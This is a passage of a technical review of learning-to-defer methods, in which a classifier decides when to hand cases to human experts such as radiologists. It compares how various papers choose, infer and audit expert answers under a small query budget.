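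With three or more experts, the assumption doesn't guarantee a finite $K$. Suppose only expert A is right about an image, and two routers both give A a score of 0.4. One gives B 0.5 and C 0.1, and the other gives B 0.1 and C 0.5. The routers have the same loss on this image but score B and C differently, so no finite $K$ can relate the two quantities. The paper's appendix rules this out with an averaging step that does not hold in general. The bound on the router's loss is unaffected because it doesn't use $K$.

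### How much of the saving comes from choosing the queries

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten public datasets, with five random splits of each. A dataset with $n$ classes had $n$ simulated experts, each of whom was always right on one class and guessed at random on the others. The candidate models were 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regressions, each fitted to between 30 and 500 cases. The algorithm was about as accurate as a standard method that queries every expert on every case.

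For the six datasets with two classes, the paper reports a figure of 35 to 40 percent, which it describes in one place as the share of queries that remained and in another as the reduction. It must be the share that remained, because with two experts and at most one query per round, the algorithm can make at most 50 percent of the standard method's queries. A reduction of 35 to 40 percent would leave at least 60 percent.

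Much of the saving therefore comes from asking only one expert per round. Choosing that expert at random, without selecting cases, would already produce the shares in the third column.

| Datasets | Experts | Share left by asking one random expert per round | Share the algorithm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with two classes | 2 | 50% | 35–40% |
| dna, connect-4 | 3 | 33% | below 30% |
| pendigits | 10 | 10% | below 30% |
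| letter | 26 | 3.8% | below 30% |

On the two-class datasets, the algorithm made a query in 70 to 80 percent of rounds, so selecting cases saved only 20 to 30 percent of the queries that the random rule would make. For pendigits and letter, the reported limit of 30 percent is above what the random rule would use. DeSalvo and colleagues did not run that rule as a baseline, so the experiments show that one answer per case can be enough, but not that the algorithm chooses its queries well.

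The high query rate is not surprising, because the best router was hard to distinguish from an uninformed one. In the two-class experiments, the unreliable expert for a case still guesses correctly half the time. Even a router that always identifies the reliable expert therefore has an average loss of at least 0.95 before rescaling, which it reaches by giving that expert a score of $2/3$, so $\mathcal E^*$ was far from zero. With equally common classes, a router that gives both experts a score of 0.5 has a loss of 1.04.

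Each class in this setup also has its own expert, so any model that predicts the class is a good router, and the true labels are enough to train it. A hospital would lack this advantage because it can't infer from the label "pneumonia" which of its radiologists would have recognised the disease.

### Paying for answers while the system is in use

A hospital can also learn about its radiologists during ordinary work, when each answer both settles a case and provides information. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, sees the result of its choice, and tries to maximize the total reward. The options are a fixed model and one human, and only the human's answers draw on the total budget $B$ for $T$ cases.

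The algorithm estimates the reward from each option and the cost of the human's answer, using optimistic values so that it keeps trying options it knows little about. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\text{estimated reward}-\frac{T}{B}\,\gamma_t\times\text{estimated cost}.$$

The multiplier $\gamma_t$ rises when spending is above the average rate $B/T$ and falls when it is below. If the budget covers a quarter of cases and $\gamma_t$ is 0.05, an answer that uses one unit of the budget must improve the expected reward by at least 0.2.

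Reid and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best fixed policy that keeps to the budget on average. They prove that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ if the rewards and costs follow a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, and the budget exceeds $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of cases and $d$ is the number of features. For 20 features and 50,000 cases, the threshold is about 15,000, ignoring constants. In a simulation of that size with a budget of 8,000, regret still grew more slowly than the number of cases.

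Unlike DeSalvo and colleagues, they also used answers from real people. In one dataset, 396 participants each solved ten packing puzzles, choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. A simple program did about as well on average but succeeded on different puzzles. Without a budget limit, the combined system clearly beat both. Regret grew like $t^{2/3}$ after $t$ puzzles, faster than the theory predicts, and it was substantially higher when the budget covered only half or a quarter of the puzzles.

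The other dataset had 28,997 classifications of distorted photographs by 145 people. When the algorithm used the weaker of two image models, it did significantly worse with a budget for a quarter of the cases than with larger budgets. Many people took much longer than the median time, and the algorithm could not predict these times well enough to use the budget efficiently. A hospital that pays a fixed price per reading would avoid this problem.

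Reid and colleagues call extending the bandit approach to several experts natural, while DeSalvo and colleagues call it non-trivial. The bandit algorithm that Reid and colleagues adapted already allows any number of options and several budgets, so extending the algorithm is easy. But its guarantee covers the rewards collected while it runs, and DeSalvo and colleagues want a guarantee for the final router on new cases. An algorithm with low regret may settle on one good expert for each kind of case and never collect enough data on the others to train the best router.

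*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applies bandit methods to several experts, who may come and go. It proves regret of order $(n+n_e)T^{2/3}$ for $n$ labels, or $(n+n_e)\sqrt T$ when there is little noise. It notes that with a fixed set of experts, the problem becomes a contextual bandit with one option for each label and each expert.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* replaces the fixed budget with a fee for each answer and lets the system correct the answers it receives. A forecaster who is always two degrees too high is valuable to a system that can subtract two, but not to one that must use the forecast unchanged. Similarly, when a diagnosis has only two possible labels, reversing the radiologist's answer wherever a perfect error model predicts an error always gives the true label.

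In tests on weather data from Jena in Germany, where the experts were other machine models, the method had the lowest total cost at all six fee levels. As the fee rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds with a query fell from 96 percent to 0.1 percent. With a fee, the amount of expert time used depends on how useful the answers are, but a hospital with a fixed number of expert hours could still exceed them.

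### Estimating the skill of crowd workers

Crowdsourcing researchers studied the choice of whom to ask before deferral systems existed. They usually had no true labels, so they had to estimate each worker's skill and the correct answers at the same time. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) covers much of this literature. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, use a model in which worker $i$ labels task $j$ correctly with probability

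$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the worker's skill and $\beta_j>0$ is higher for easier tasks. After each answer, their algorithm updates all the estimates. It then picks the task whose label is most uncertain and gives it to the most skilled worker who has not yet labelled it.

The simulation had 24 workers and 750 tasks. All workers were right on the 500 easy tasks. On the 250 hard ones, the eight good workers were right 95 percent of the time and the sixteen bad workers 54 percent. Each task began with labels from two random workers. The algorithm labelled almost all tasks correctly after about 3,300 of the 18,000 possible answers, including the initial labels. Going through the tasks in order with random workers needed about 5,500 answers to reach the same accuracy. Choosing both tasks and workers at random reached 94 percent accuracy with that many answers.

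If the system always asks the worker who seems best, a good worker who makes a few early mistakes may never get another task, so the estimate of their skill never recovers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested rules that sometimes choose someone else. One rule picks a worker at random in 10 percent of rounds and the apparent best in the rest. Asking the worker whose skill is least known would improve the skill estimates fastest, but many of those answers would come from poor workers.

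A hospital already has the true labels, but it needs a model that lets the radiologists' relative skill vary by image. The formula above can't represent two radiologists who are each better on different images, because a worker with a higher $\alpha$ is more likely to be right on every task. Routing cases to a second radiologist who is worse on everything helps only if that radiologist is cheaper or more available.

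Fitting a separate error model for each radiologist allows for their different strengths but divides the budget. With 300 queries and five radiologists, each model would get only 60 answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* shares information between experts in a way that a hospital could adapt. It fits one correction to all experts' answers and another to each expert's own answers, then takes a weighted average of the two. The weights are equal for a new expert, then shift towards whichever correction has better predicted that expert's errors. The model for a new radiologist can therefore start by drawing on colleagues' answers, and rely on them less if the new radiologist turns out to be different.

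## Choosing queries for neural networks with a handful of predictions

Algorithms such as DoD query images on which two error models disagree, when both models fit the expert's answers so far. A neural network with millions of weights can fit twenty answers from a radiologist and still predict either a correct answer or an error on almost any other image. Nearly every image then lies in the disagreement region, so DoD would choose its first queries almost at random. For neural networks, researchers use simpler rules, often with fewer than ten expert predictions per class.

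### Four ways to use a small budget

The simplest rule is to pick the same number of random images from each class, which the hospital can do because it has the true labels. If 10 percent of its X-rays show pneumonia, twenty images picked at random from the whole set contain two pneumonia cases on average and have a 12 percent chance of containing none, while a balanced sample of twenty contains ten. But a balanced sample misrepresents the radiologist's overall accuracy. A radiologist who is right on 95 percent of healthy images and 70 percent of pneumonia images is right on 92.5 percent of all cases but only 82.5 percent of a balanced sample. The hospital has to weight the answers by how common each class is to correct for this.

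Uncertainty sampling fits one error model to the answers so far and queries the images whose predicted chance of an error is closest to 0.5. Because it relies on a single model, it can keep querying near one boundary and never find a better one, as Dasgupta described. A small budget makes this worse, because after ten answers a prediction of 0.5 may only mean that the image looks unlike any the radiologist has read so far.

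Another option is to query typical images. The hospital can group its X-rays by the features its classifier computes, then ask the radiologist about an image near the centre of each large group. If a group holds 8 percent of cases, the radiologist's prediction on a typical member is useful evidence about how they would do on the rest, whereas a prediction on an unusual image may be informative only about that image. This rule can miss the radiologist's errors if they lie in a small group.

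The hospital can also stop asking the expert early and infer the remaining answers with an error model, as Mozannar and Sontag did. It can do this with any of the selection rules, although most researchers have used random queries.

### How ActiveHAI selects cases

*ActiveHAI*, a 2025 paper on medical diagnosis by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, tests a rule for choosing queries with three to eight expert predictions per class. The system combines a doctor's answer with the classifier's on every case rather than deferring, so it reduces the doctor's work only during training. The system uses the queries to learn how far to trust each of the doctor's answers.

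An evaluator module does this job. It takes the features that the classifier has computed for a case and adds a vector of numbers that represents the doctor's answer. A linear layer and a softmax then turn the sum into a probability for each diagnosis. The classifier stays fixed, so the few expert predictions only have to train the answer vectors and the linear layer. With $E(x,m)_j$ for the evaluator's probability of diagnosis $j$ and $M(x)_j$ for the classifier's, the combined probability is

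$$\frac{E(x,m)_j\,M(x)_j}{\sum_k E(x,m)_k\,M(x)_k}.$$

In the paper's example, a doctor looks at a colon slide and answers "adenoma". The evaluator gives adenoma a probability of 0.66 and a serrated lesion 0.21, while the classifier gives them 0.31 and 0.63. Multiplying the two probabilities for each diagnosis gives about 0.20 for adenoma and 0.13 for a serrated lesion. After rescaling, adenoma has a probability of 0.59, so the combined prediction agrees with the doctor. Multiplying is justified if the doctor's and the classifier's estimates are independent once the diagnosis is known, but that assumption is optimistic when both rely on the same slide. Training the evaluator on the combined prediction may partly compensate for the dependence.

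The selection procedure works as follows.

1. Ask the doctor about two random cases from each class and train the evaluator on the answers.
2. For each class, draw 100 random cases that the doctor has not read.
3. Assume that the doctor would diagnose each of them correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator would then give the true label, and compute the score $|p-0.5|$.
4. Sort the 100 cases from the highest score to the lowest. Pick one at random from a window of about five cases near the middle of the list.
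5. Ask the doctor about the chosen cases, retrain the evaluator, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A case with $p=0.5$ has a score of 0 and goes to the bottom of the list. Cases with $p=0.97$ and $p=0.03$ both score 0.47 and go to the top, although the evaluator would accept a correct answer from the doctor in one case and reject a correct answer in the other. The median window avoids both ends of the list.

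### What the selection gained

Zhao and colleagues used three datasets. MZ-10 contains consultation records for ten childhood diseases, DR-5 contains retinal images in five grades of diabetic eye disease, and Chaoyang-3 contains colon slides in three classes. The answers in DR-5 came from one ophthalmologist and those in Chaoyang-3 from one pathologist, but the doctors for MZ-10 were synthetic. The next table compares the median window with random selection, using the same evaluator for both. The MZ-10 results are for the weakest set of synthetic doctors, who were right on about 66 percent of cases.

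| Dataset | Predictions per class (total) | Accuracy, median window | Accuracy, random | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MZ-10 | 3 (30) | 79.84 ± 1.65 | 78.24 ± 2.35 | 1.6 |
| DR-5 | 3 (15) | 58.03 ± 3.82 | 56.13 ± 4.53 | 1.9 |
| Chaoyang-3 | 3 (9) | 72.20 ± 3.36 | 71.30 ± 3.54 | 0.9 |
| MZ-10 | 8 (80) | 81.88 ± 1.44 | 80.86 ± 1.52 | 1.0 |
| DR-5 | 8 (40) | 59.98 ± 2.79 | 59.77 ± 3.09 | 0.2 |
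| Chaoyang-3 | 8 (24) | 74.34 ± 2.47 | 73.96 ± 3.10 | 0.4 |

Every gain is smaller than the spreads beside it, but each figure is an average over 50 runs, so a gain can still be real. If the spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the gains are 3.9, 2.3 and 1.3 standard errors at three predictions per class, and 3.4, 0.4 and 0.7 at eight. The advantage had therefore practically disappeared at eight predictions per class on the two datasets with real doctors.

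A hospital would run the procedure only once for each doctor. Under the same assumptions, and with normally distributed results, selection at three predictions per class would beat random queries in about 71, 63 and 57 percent of single runs. The advantage looks better when measured in queries saved, since random selection needed about five predictions per class on MZ-10, and between four and five on the other two datasets, to match what the median window reached with three.

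In the paper's main result, eight of the doctor's predictions per class gave 97.2 percent of the accuracy reached with all of them, while random queries gave 96.3 percent. The evaluator accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of queries does. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the doctor gives each answer for each true label, accuracy at three predictions per class fell by 2.4 to 2.8 points on the datasets in the table.

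MZ-10 has the most convincing gains, but we can learn little from them about finding a doctor's weaknesses. Each synthetic doctor had a fixed accuracy for each disease, so the doctor was equally likely to misdiagnose any two patients with the same disease, and one was as informative about the doctor as the other. The gain must have come from choosing cases that were better for training the evaluator. In deferral, the hospital wants to know which images the radiologist misreads, and the data from real doctors give much weaker evidence that the median window helps with that.

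The window also started at different positions, at case 65 of 100 for the weakest synthetic doctors, 55 for DR-5, and 50 elsewhere. The paper describes no separate validation data for this choice, so tuning may explain part of the gain. A hospital with nine answers from a new radiologist would have no reliable way to tune the starting position.

### Why the most ambiguous cases did worse

Zhao and colleagues moved the window through the sorted list in steps of ten. Accuracy rose, peaked when the window started somewhere between 40 and 70, and then fell. The evaluator therefore learned less from the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5, which are at the end of the list, than from cases in the middle. Widening the window also lowered accuracy.

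They suggest that cases near the median better represent the whole set. No experiment in the paper isolates the cause, but the evaluator is an obvious possible one. In the first round of selection, it has been trained on two answers per class, so its probabilities are rough estimates. Choosing the most extreme estimates tends to select cases where the evaluator is badly wrong, or cases that are unusual for reasons unrelated to the doctor.

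Querying ambiguous cases can be unhelpful even when the evaluator is right that they are ambiguous. If a doctor really is inconsistent on some kind of image, a single answer is close to random and may mislead the system, and with eight answers per class it makes up an eighth of the evidence for its class. Zhu and Nowak's noise-seeking learners also waste queries on cases where the answers are noisy.

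When there are many classes, the score can also treat a clear prediction as uncertain. With ten diseases, a probability of 0.5 for the true label leaves an average of 0.056 for each of the others, so the true label may be the evaluator's clear top prediction. In deferral, 0.5 is the wrong target even with two outcomes, because the decision depends on how the radiologist compares with the classifier.

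These results are evidence against plain uncertainty sampling when there are very few answers, but they don't show that typical images are the best queries. The median window sorts cases by the evaluator's output, regardless of how many other cases look similar. Testing whether typical images are best would require selecting them by their features.

### Inferring one expert's missing predictions

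Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, query the expert once, on a random sample balanced by class. They train a network on all the true labels, then fit a single layer on its learned features to predict whether the expert will be right or wrong. This error model fills in the expert's answers on all the other training images, and any standard deferral method can use the result. Some of these methods need a specific label from the expert, so where the model predicts an error, the researchers fill in a random wrong label.

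The error model also learns from images the expert never saw, which is called semi-supervised learning. In one version, FixMatch, the model predicts the outcome for a slightly altered copy of such an image. If that prediction is confident, training pushes the model to predict the same outcome for a heavily distorted copy. Semi-supervised learning helps only if images that look alike tend to have the same outcome.

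The first test used CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 photographs in 100 classes that form 20 larger groups. The classifier had to name each photograph's group. One synthetic expert was reliable on 60 of the 100 classes and another on 90. With six expert predictions per group, or 120 in total, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.0 percent of the accuracy it had with predictions for all 40,000 training images for the first expert, and 98.8 percent for the second.

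Most of the performance came from the features. The next table shows how well different error models predicted the weaker expert's outcomes, measured by the $F_{0.5}$ score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on precision.

| Error model | 40 predictions | 120 predictions | 5,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch on the raw images | 68.8 | 74.9 | 82.7 |
| One layer on the learned features | 75.7 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
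| Support vector machine on the learned features | 74.5 | 81.6 | 89.2 |
| FixMatch on the learned features | 79.7 | 84.1 | 87.0 |

A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, overtook FixMatch once the expert had supplied 1,000 predictions, so semi-supervised learning is mainly useful below that number. The experiment also favoured the method, because Hemmer and colleagues chose the experts' strong classes partly by how similar the classes were in the features of a pretrained network with the same design as their feature network. The experts' errors were therefore related to the kind of features from which the error model learned.

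The second test used a real radiologist's readings of 2,350 chest X-rays for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Twelve readings, six from each class, gave 99.1 percent of the full-data accuracy with Mozannar and Sontag's method and 98.8 percent with two other methods. Twelve readings take about 33 minutes at 2.79 minutes each. All of these systems were more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

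However, twelve readings may not have revealed much about where this radiologist errs. The error model's $F_{0.5}$ score was about 92 with eight readings and no higher with 500. If a radiologist is right on 90 percent of images, a model that always predicts a correct reading also scores about 92. The paper does not report that baseline, so the good result may come largely from learning that the radiologist was usually right.

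Compared with systems trained on all the readings, the gap in accuracy between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the deferral method. The gap between men and women shrank for two methods and grew slightly for the third. Hemmer and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias, but an error model trained on twelve patients can't have learned much about any age group.

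### Filling in gaps across several experts

In many hospitals, each radiologist has read only some of the training images. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) designed a method for such records in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*. They object to filling in the missing answers before training the deferral system, because any mistakes in those answers carry over into the system. Their method does both together, using expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating the missing answers and updating the system.

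In the first step, the computer estimates the probability of each answer a missing expert might have given on an image. It also uses the true label to estimate who should decide the case. In the second step, it uses these estimates and the real answers to refit a network for each expert, the classifier, and the router that assigns cases. The two steps then repeat, with the refitted networks giving better estimates. Because the missing answers remain probabilities, an uncertain guess has less influence than it would as a hard pseudo-label.

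The researchers removed answers at random and measured accuracy as the share of images handled by the classifier went from none to all. The next table gives the area under this accuracy curve, multiplied by 100, when 70 percent of each expert's answers were missing. For each image, the simple baseline considers only the experts who answered it.

| Data | Answers left per expert | Simple baseline | Best semi-supervised baseline | Probabilistic method | Any method, no answers missing |
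|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 synthetic experts | 15,000 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Colon slides, 2 pathologists | about 1,200 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Mouse bone images, 8 annotators | about 1,700 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 79.6 |

The probabilistic method did best throughout, but even with 70 percent of answers missing, far more than a handful remain. At 2.79 minutes each, 1,200 readings would take 56 hours. The mouse bone results are also hard to interpret because every method did better with missing answers than with complete ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images.

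On CIFAR-100, semi-supervised learning did worse than not filling in the answers at all, the opposite of what Hemmer and colleagues' work would suggest. Much of the difference comes from the synthetic experts, which were always right on ten of the 20 groups and wrong at random half the time on the rest. An expert could therefore be right on one image and wrong on a nearly identical one. The baselines may also have been weaker than the original method, since Nguyen and colleagues describe them as networks that imitate each expert's labels, without the separate model that uses learned features to predict whether the expert is right.

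They also tested their method on the X-ray readings of the radiologist from the 2023 study. With 20 percent of the readings missing, it scored 93.4 and the best alternative scored 92.3. They report that this radiologist was 99 percent accurate, which means that a model that always predicted a correct reading would have an $F_{0.5}$ score of about 99. That is well above the scores of all the error models that Hemmer and colleagues fitted for the same radiologist. The two teams may have prepared the labels differently, but the discrepancy is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the result with twelve readings.

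With such an accurate radiologist, deferring every case would be best if the radiologist had unlimited time. The method therefore lets the hospital set limits during training on each person's share of the work. One test used three pathologists and a classifier that handled about a quarter of the slides. Without limits, the system sent 46 percent of all slides to the most accurate pathologist, and its overall accuracy was 97.4 percent. Dividing the work about equally reduced accuracy to 96.4 percent.

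### Using colleagues' answers to learn about a new expert

Expectation-maximisation has to train a separate network on each expert's answers. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train one system that can adapt to experts who were not in its training data. Its rejector receives the image and a context set, which is a small set of cases that the available expert has already answered. They suggest that a radiologist could produce this set by reading a few old images before a shift.

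The system trains on context sets from many experts and learns how an expert's past answers relate to later ones. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn about a person. For a new expert, a network turns each past case, with its true label and the expert's answer, into a vector. It then averages the vectors and passes the result to the rejector, with no retraining. A more elaborate version gives extra weight to past cases that resemble the current image. A simpler approach, also tested, trains a system for the average expert and then fine-tunes it for a few steps on the new expert's answers.

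A small simulation illustrates why a deferral system shouldn't rely on the experts' average accuracy. Three experts were right on 1, 80 and 95 percent of cases, and the classifier could only guess on one group of cases. The experts' average accuracy was 59 percent, so a system built for the average expert sent that group to whoever was available, including the expert who was nearly always wrong. With 60 past answers from each expert, the adaptive system deferred the whole group to the best expert and no cases to the worst.

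The image experiments in *Learning to Defer to a Population* used context sets of 50 answers for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 and 140 for skin lesions. A radiologist would need 2.3 hours for 50 readings and 6.5 hours for 140. The experiments used ten synthetic experts for training, then five of those and five new ones for testing. The adaptive system was more accurate than the one for the average expert, but its advantage shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike. When a new expert had no context set, the adaptive system kept almost 99 percent of cases for the classifier, a cautious default that makes almost no use of the expert.

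This approach shifts work from the new radiologist to their colleagues, who must supply the answers for meta-learning. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces that work with semi-supervised learning. One shared error model uses an expert's context set to predict whether that expert would be right on any other image. It fills in the missing answers for the whole group, and these are used to train an adaptive system of the kind Tailor and colleagues designed.

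The researchers simulated ten experts and varied the number of real answers from each. The next table gives the accuracy of the version that weights similar cases.

| Dataset | Answers per expert | Classifier alone | Expert alone | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | 100 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | about 82% | 88.8% |
| Traffic signs | 86 | 74.8% | 86.9% | 92.9% |

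These results, which covered both new and familiar experts, were close to those of systems trained on every expert's true answers. But 100 answers from each of ten experts is still 1,000 answers, and each expert in the test supplied a context set of 50.

The synthetic experts were also unusually easy to learn. Each was always right on a fixed set of classes and always wrong on the rest. Since the true labels are known, one answer per class would be enough to show which training images such an expert gets right. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs consistent experts and that a few noisy answers in the initial set can do disproportionate harm. The experts' skill also mattered. When each expert was right on only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the system was 3.6 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

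### When to select, infer or do both

Whether a hospital should infer missing answers depends mostly on whether the radiologist's errors vary with what the image shows. Zhao and colleagues provide further evidence with a baseline that added inferred answers to a confusion matrix. The next table compares it with a confusion matrix built only from the doctor's real answers, with three answers per class.

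| Dataset | How the doctor's errors arise | Real answers only | With inferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MZ-10, weakest synthetic doctors | at random within each disease | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| DR-5 | real ophthalmologist | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| Chaoyang-3 | real pathologist | 69.0% | 70.0% |

Inferring answers made results worse when the errors were unrelated to the individual case, as in the CIFAR-100 test by Nguyen and colleagues. It improved results for both real doctors, although on the colon slides it was making them worse by eight answers per class (73.0 percent without inferred answers, 71.3 percent with them). A radiologist whose errors depend heavily on patients' notes would be closer to the synthetic doctors of MZ-10.

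If a new radiologist has an hour to spare, it is sensible to infer their errors from a balanced random sample of images. The hospital can prepare the images in advance, and the radiologist can read about 21 of them in one sitting without waiting for a model to retrain. If the errors turn out to depend only on the diagnosis, the hospital should estimate one accuracy for each class rather than try to predict errors image by image.

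Selecting images by the error model's output requires several sessions and some initial answers. The only evidence for it at this scale is average gains of one or two points in a system that doesn't defer. Skipping images that a fixed classifier already handles well, as in the search for rare errors, is easier to justify. It requires no initial answers from the radiologist, and all 21 readings can go to images where deferral could help.

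Colleagues' answers are worth using when staff change often and the hospital already has readings from many radiologists. With readings from only one or two earlier radiologists, a meta-learning system would have too few people to learn from. If several permanent radiologists have each read part of a large archive, the method of Nguyen and colleagues is a better fit. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

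None of these papers tests active selection together with semi-supervised inference in a deferral system, though Hemmer and colleagues name better selection as a next step. Combining the two could cause a problem, because semi-supervised learning works best when the images with answers resemble those without, and a selection rule deliberately makes them differ. ActiveHAI reports a possible example. When the researchers built a confusion matrix from the selected answers, accuracy for the weakest synthetic doctors fell from 77.4 to 75.7 percent as the number of answers per class rose from three to eight. With random answers, it rose from 76.3 to 76.9 percent. The reason is unclear, and the selected answers helped a little with the two real doctors.

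A hospital that wants to try both could have the radiologist read a balanced random sample in the first session, then fit an error model with semi-supervised learning. In the second session, the radiologist could read some new random images and some on which the classifier is weak and the error model is unsure whether the radiologist would do better.

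## Checking the learned error region and deciding when to query again

After the last query, the hospital needs to know how good its error model and deferral system are. The radiologist's answers so far are a poor test, because the algorithm chose the images for being hard to predict.

### Why accuracy on the queried images misleads

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 X-rays. The radiologist errs on 2 percent of the 9,000 easy ones and 40 percent of the 1,000 hard ones, which makes 580 errors, or 5.8 percent. A selection rule picks 50 X-rays from each group to query, and the radiologist errs at these same rates on the queried X-rays.

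| Images | Number | Queried | Errors found | Images per query | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 50 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 21 | | 580 |

The radiologist's raw error rate on the queried images is 21 percent, more than three times the true rate. A hospital that relied on the raw rate might stop deferring to a good radiologist.

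The error model has the opposite problem of looking too accurate on the queried images. DoD keeps only models that match every answer so far, so its final model is right on all of those images, however badly it does elsewhere. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes how the two biases can partly offset each other, since choosing difficult cases raises the measured error and overfitting lowers it, but a hospital can't count on them to cancel.

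Inverse-probability weighting, which the router algorithm of DeSalvo and colleagues also uses, corrects the first bias. Each queried easy image in the table stands for 180 images and each hard one for 20, so the weighted count is 580 errors, which is exactly right. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a learner that never queries the same image twice and bases each choice on earlier answers. If the learner makes $M$ queries from a pool of $N$ images, and $q_m$ is the probability with which it picked the $m$-th image, that answer gets the weight

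$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

When the learner picks at random, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1.

A weighted estimate can be more precise or much less precise than one from a random sample, depending on how the queries are split between easy and hard images. With 50 of each, its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 100 random images. With 10 easy images and 90 hard ones, it rises to 4.0 because a single error among the easy images would count as 900 errors.

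Weighting also requires every remaining image to have some chance of selection. DoD violates this by skipping all images on which its models agree. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then leaves out any errors on the skipped images. If a rule never queries 80 percent of images and the radiologist errs on 5 percent of those, the estimate is 4 percentage points too low. Farquhar and colleagues propose choosing some images uniformly at random, for instance on one query in ten.

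The hospital needs new answers from the radiologist to test the error model, even if it weights the existing ones correctly. The proofs assume that the model under test does not depend on the answers, but the hospital fitted the error model to the existing ones. It can still use the weighted queries to estimate the radiologist's own error rate, because that estimate involves no fitted model.

### What a separate audit costs

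In an audit, the hospital stops updating the error model, draws new images at random and has the radiologist read them. If 299 checks turn up no mistakes, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, by the calculation used earlier for finding a rare error. Those checks take 13.9 hours of reading. In the cut-off example, DoD needed only 17 queries, or about 47 minutes, to bring the expected error below 1 percent.

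A less than perfect result requires a larger audit.

| Mistakes allowed | Random checks needed | Radiologist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 13.9 hours |
| 1 | 473 | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 628 | 29.2 hours |

The hospital has to choose a row in advance. If it plans 299 checks but extends the audit to 473 if it finds one mistake, a model with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

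The error model can't pass this audit if the radiologist is too inconsistent. If they depart from their usual pattern on 5 percent of readings, even the best error model mispredicts 5 percent of outcomes. The hospital should then audit the deferral loss instead, which requires fewer readings. It can compute the classifier's share of the loss from its files, so it needs readings only for images that the system defers. If the system defers 20 percent of cases, the radiologist adds less than 0.01 to the loss as long as they err on less than 5 percent of those cases. The hospital can conclude that their error rate is below this limit if they read 59 random deferred images without an error, which takes 2.7 hours. The smaller audit doesn't show whether the system keeps images that the radiologist would have read better than the classifier.

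### What the queries leave untested

DoD can also bound its error without an audit. Balcan and colleagues, who distinguish finding a good model from proving that it is good, note that CAL can use the diameter of its version space as an error bound. The diameter is the largest share of cases on which two surviving models differ. If cases are evenly spread, all the surviving cut-offs lie within 0.01 of each other, and one of them is correct, then none is wrong on more than 1 percent of cases.

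That bound holds only if one of the cut-offs is correct. Suppose the radiologist misreads every image that scores above 0.70 and every image that scores between 0.20 and 0.25. If the first query has a score of 0.50 and the radiologist reads it correctly, DoD discards every cut-off below 0.50 and never queries that part of the scale again. It ends with a cut-off near 0.70 and a bound of 1 percent, although the model is wrong on about 5 percent of cases. A random audit has a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem within 59 images.

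The logarithmic saving comes from skipping images on which the models agree, but a mistake the models share can only show up on those images. The conservative method in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* has the same weakness. It stops consulting the expert on any case that lies between earlier cases with the same label (inside their convex hull). The method never errs if each label's region is convex, but it will not discover a hole in a region.

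Published query counts differ in whether they include the queries needed to verify the result. *Activized Learning* (2011) observed that all the bounds then available for noisy problems applied to algorithms that verify their own results. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) uses a count that excludes verification. A hospital that uses a count of this second kind to plan how many predictions to request from its expert has to add the predictions needed to check the learned error region.

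### When to stop querying

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, which makes the number of queries predictable but gives no evidence that the learned error region is accurate. Stopping once the disagreement region is small enough gives a guarantee if the class contains the correct error model. But one slip by the radiologist can make the region shrink around the wrong error model, and for a flexible neural network the region may hardly shrink.

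Stopping once the error model has correctly predicted, say, 20 outcomes in a row is unreliable. On random images, a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time passes this test 36 percent of the time. On images from the disagreement region, the test is far too strict because the model's predictions there may be little better than guesses, so even an excellent model could keep failing indefinitely.

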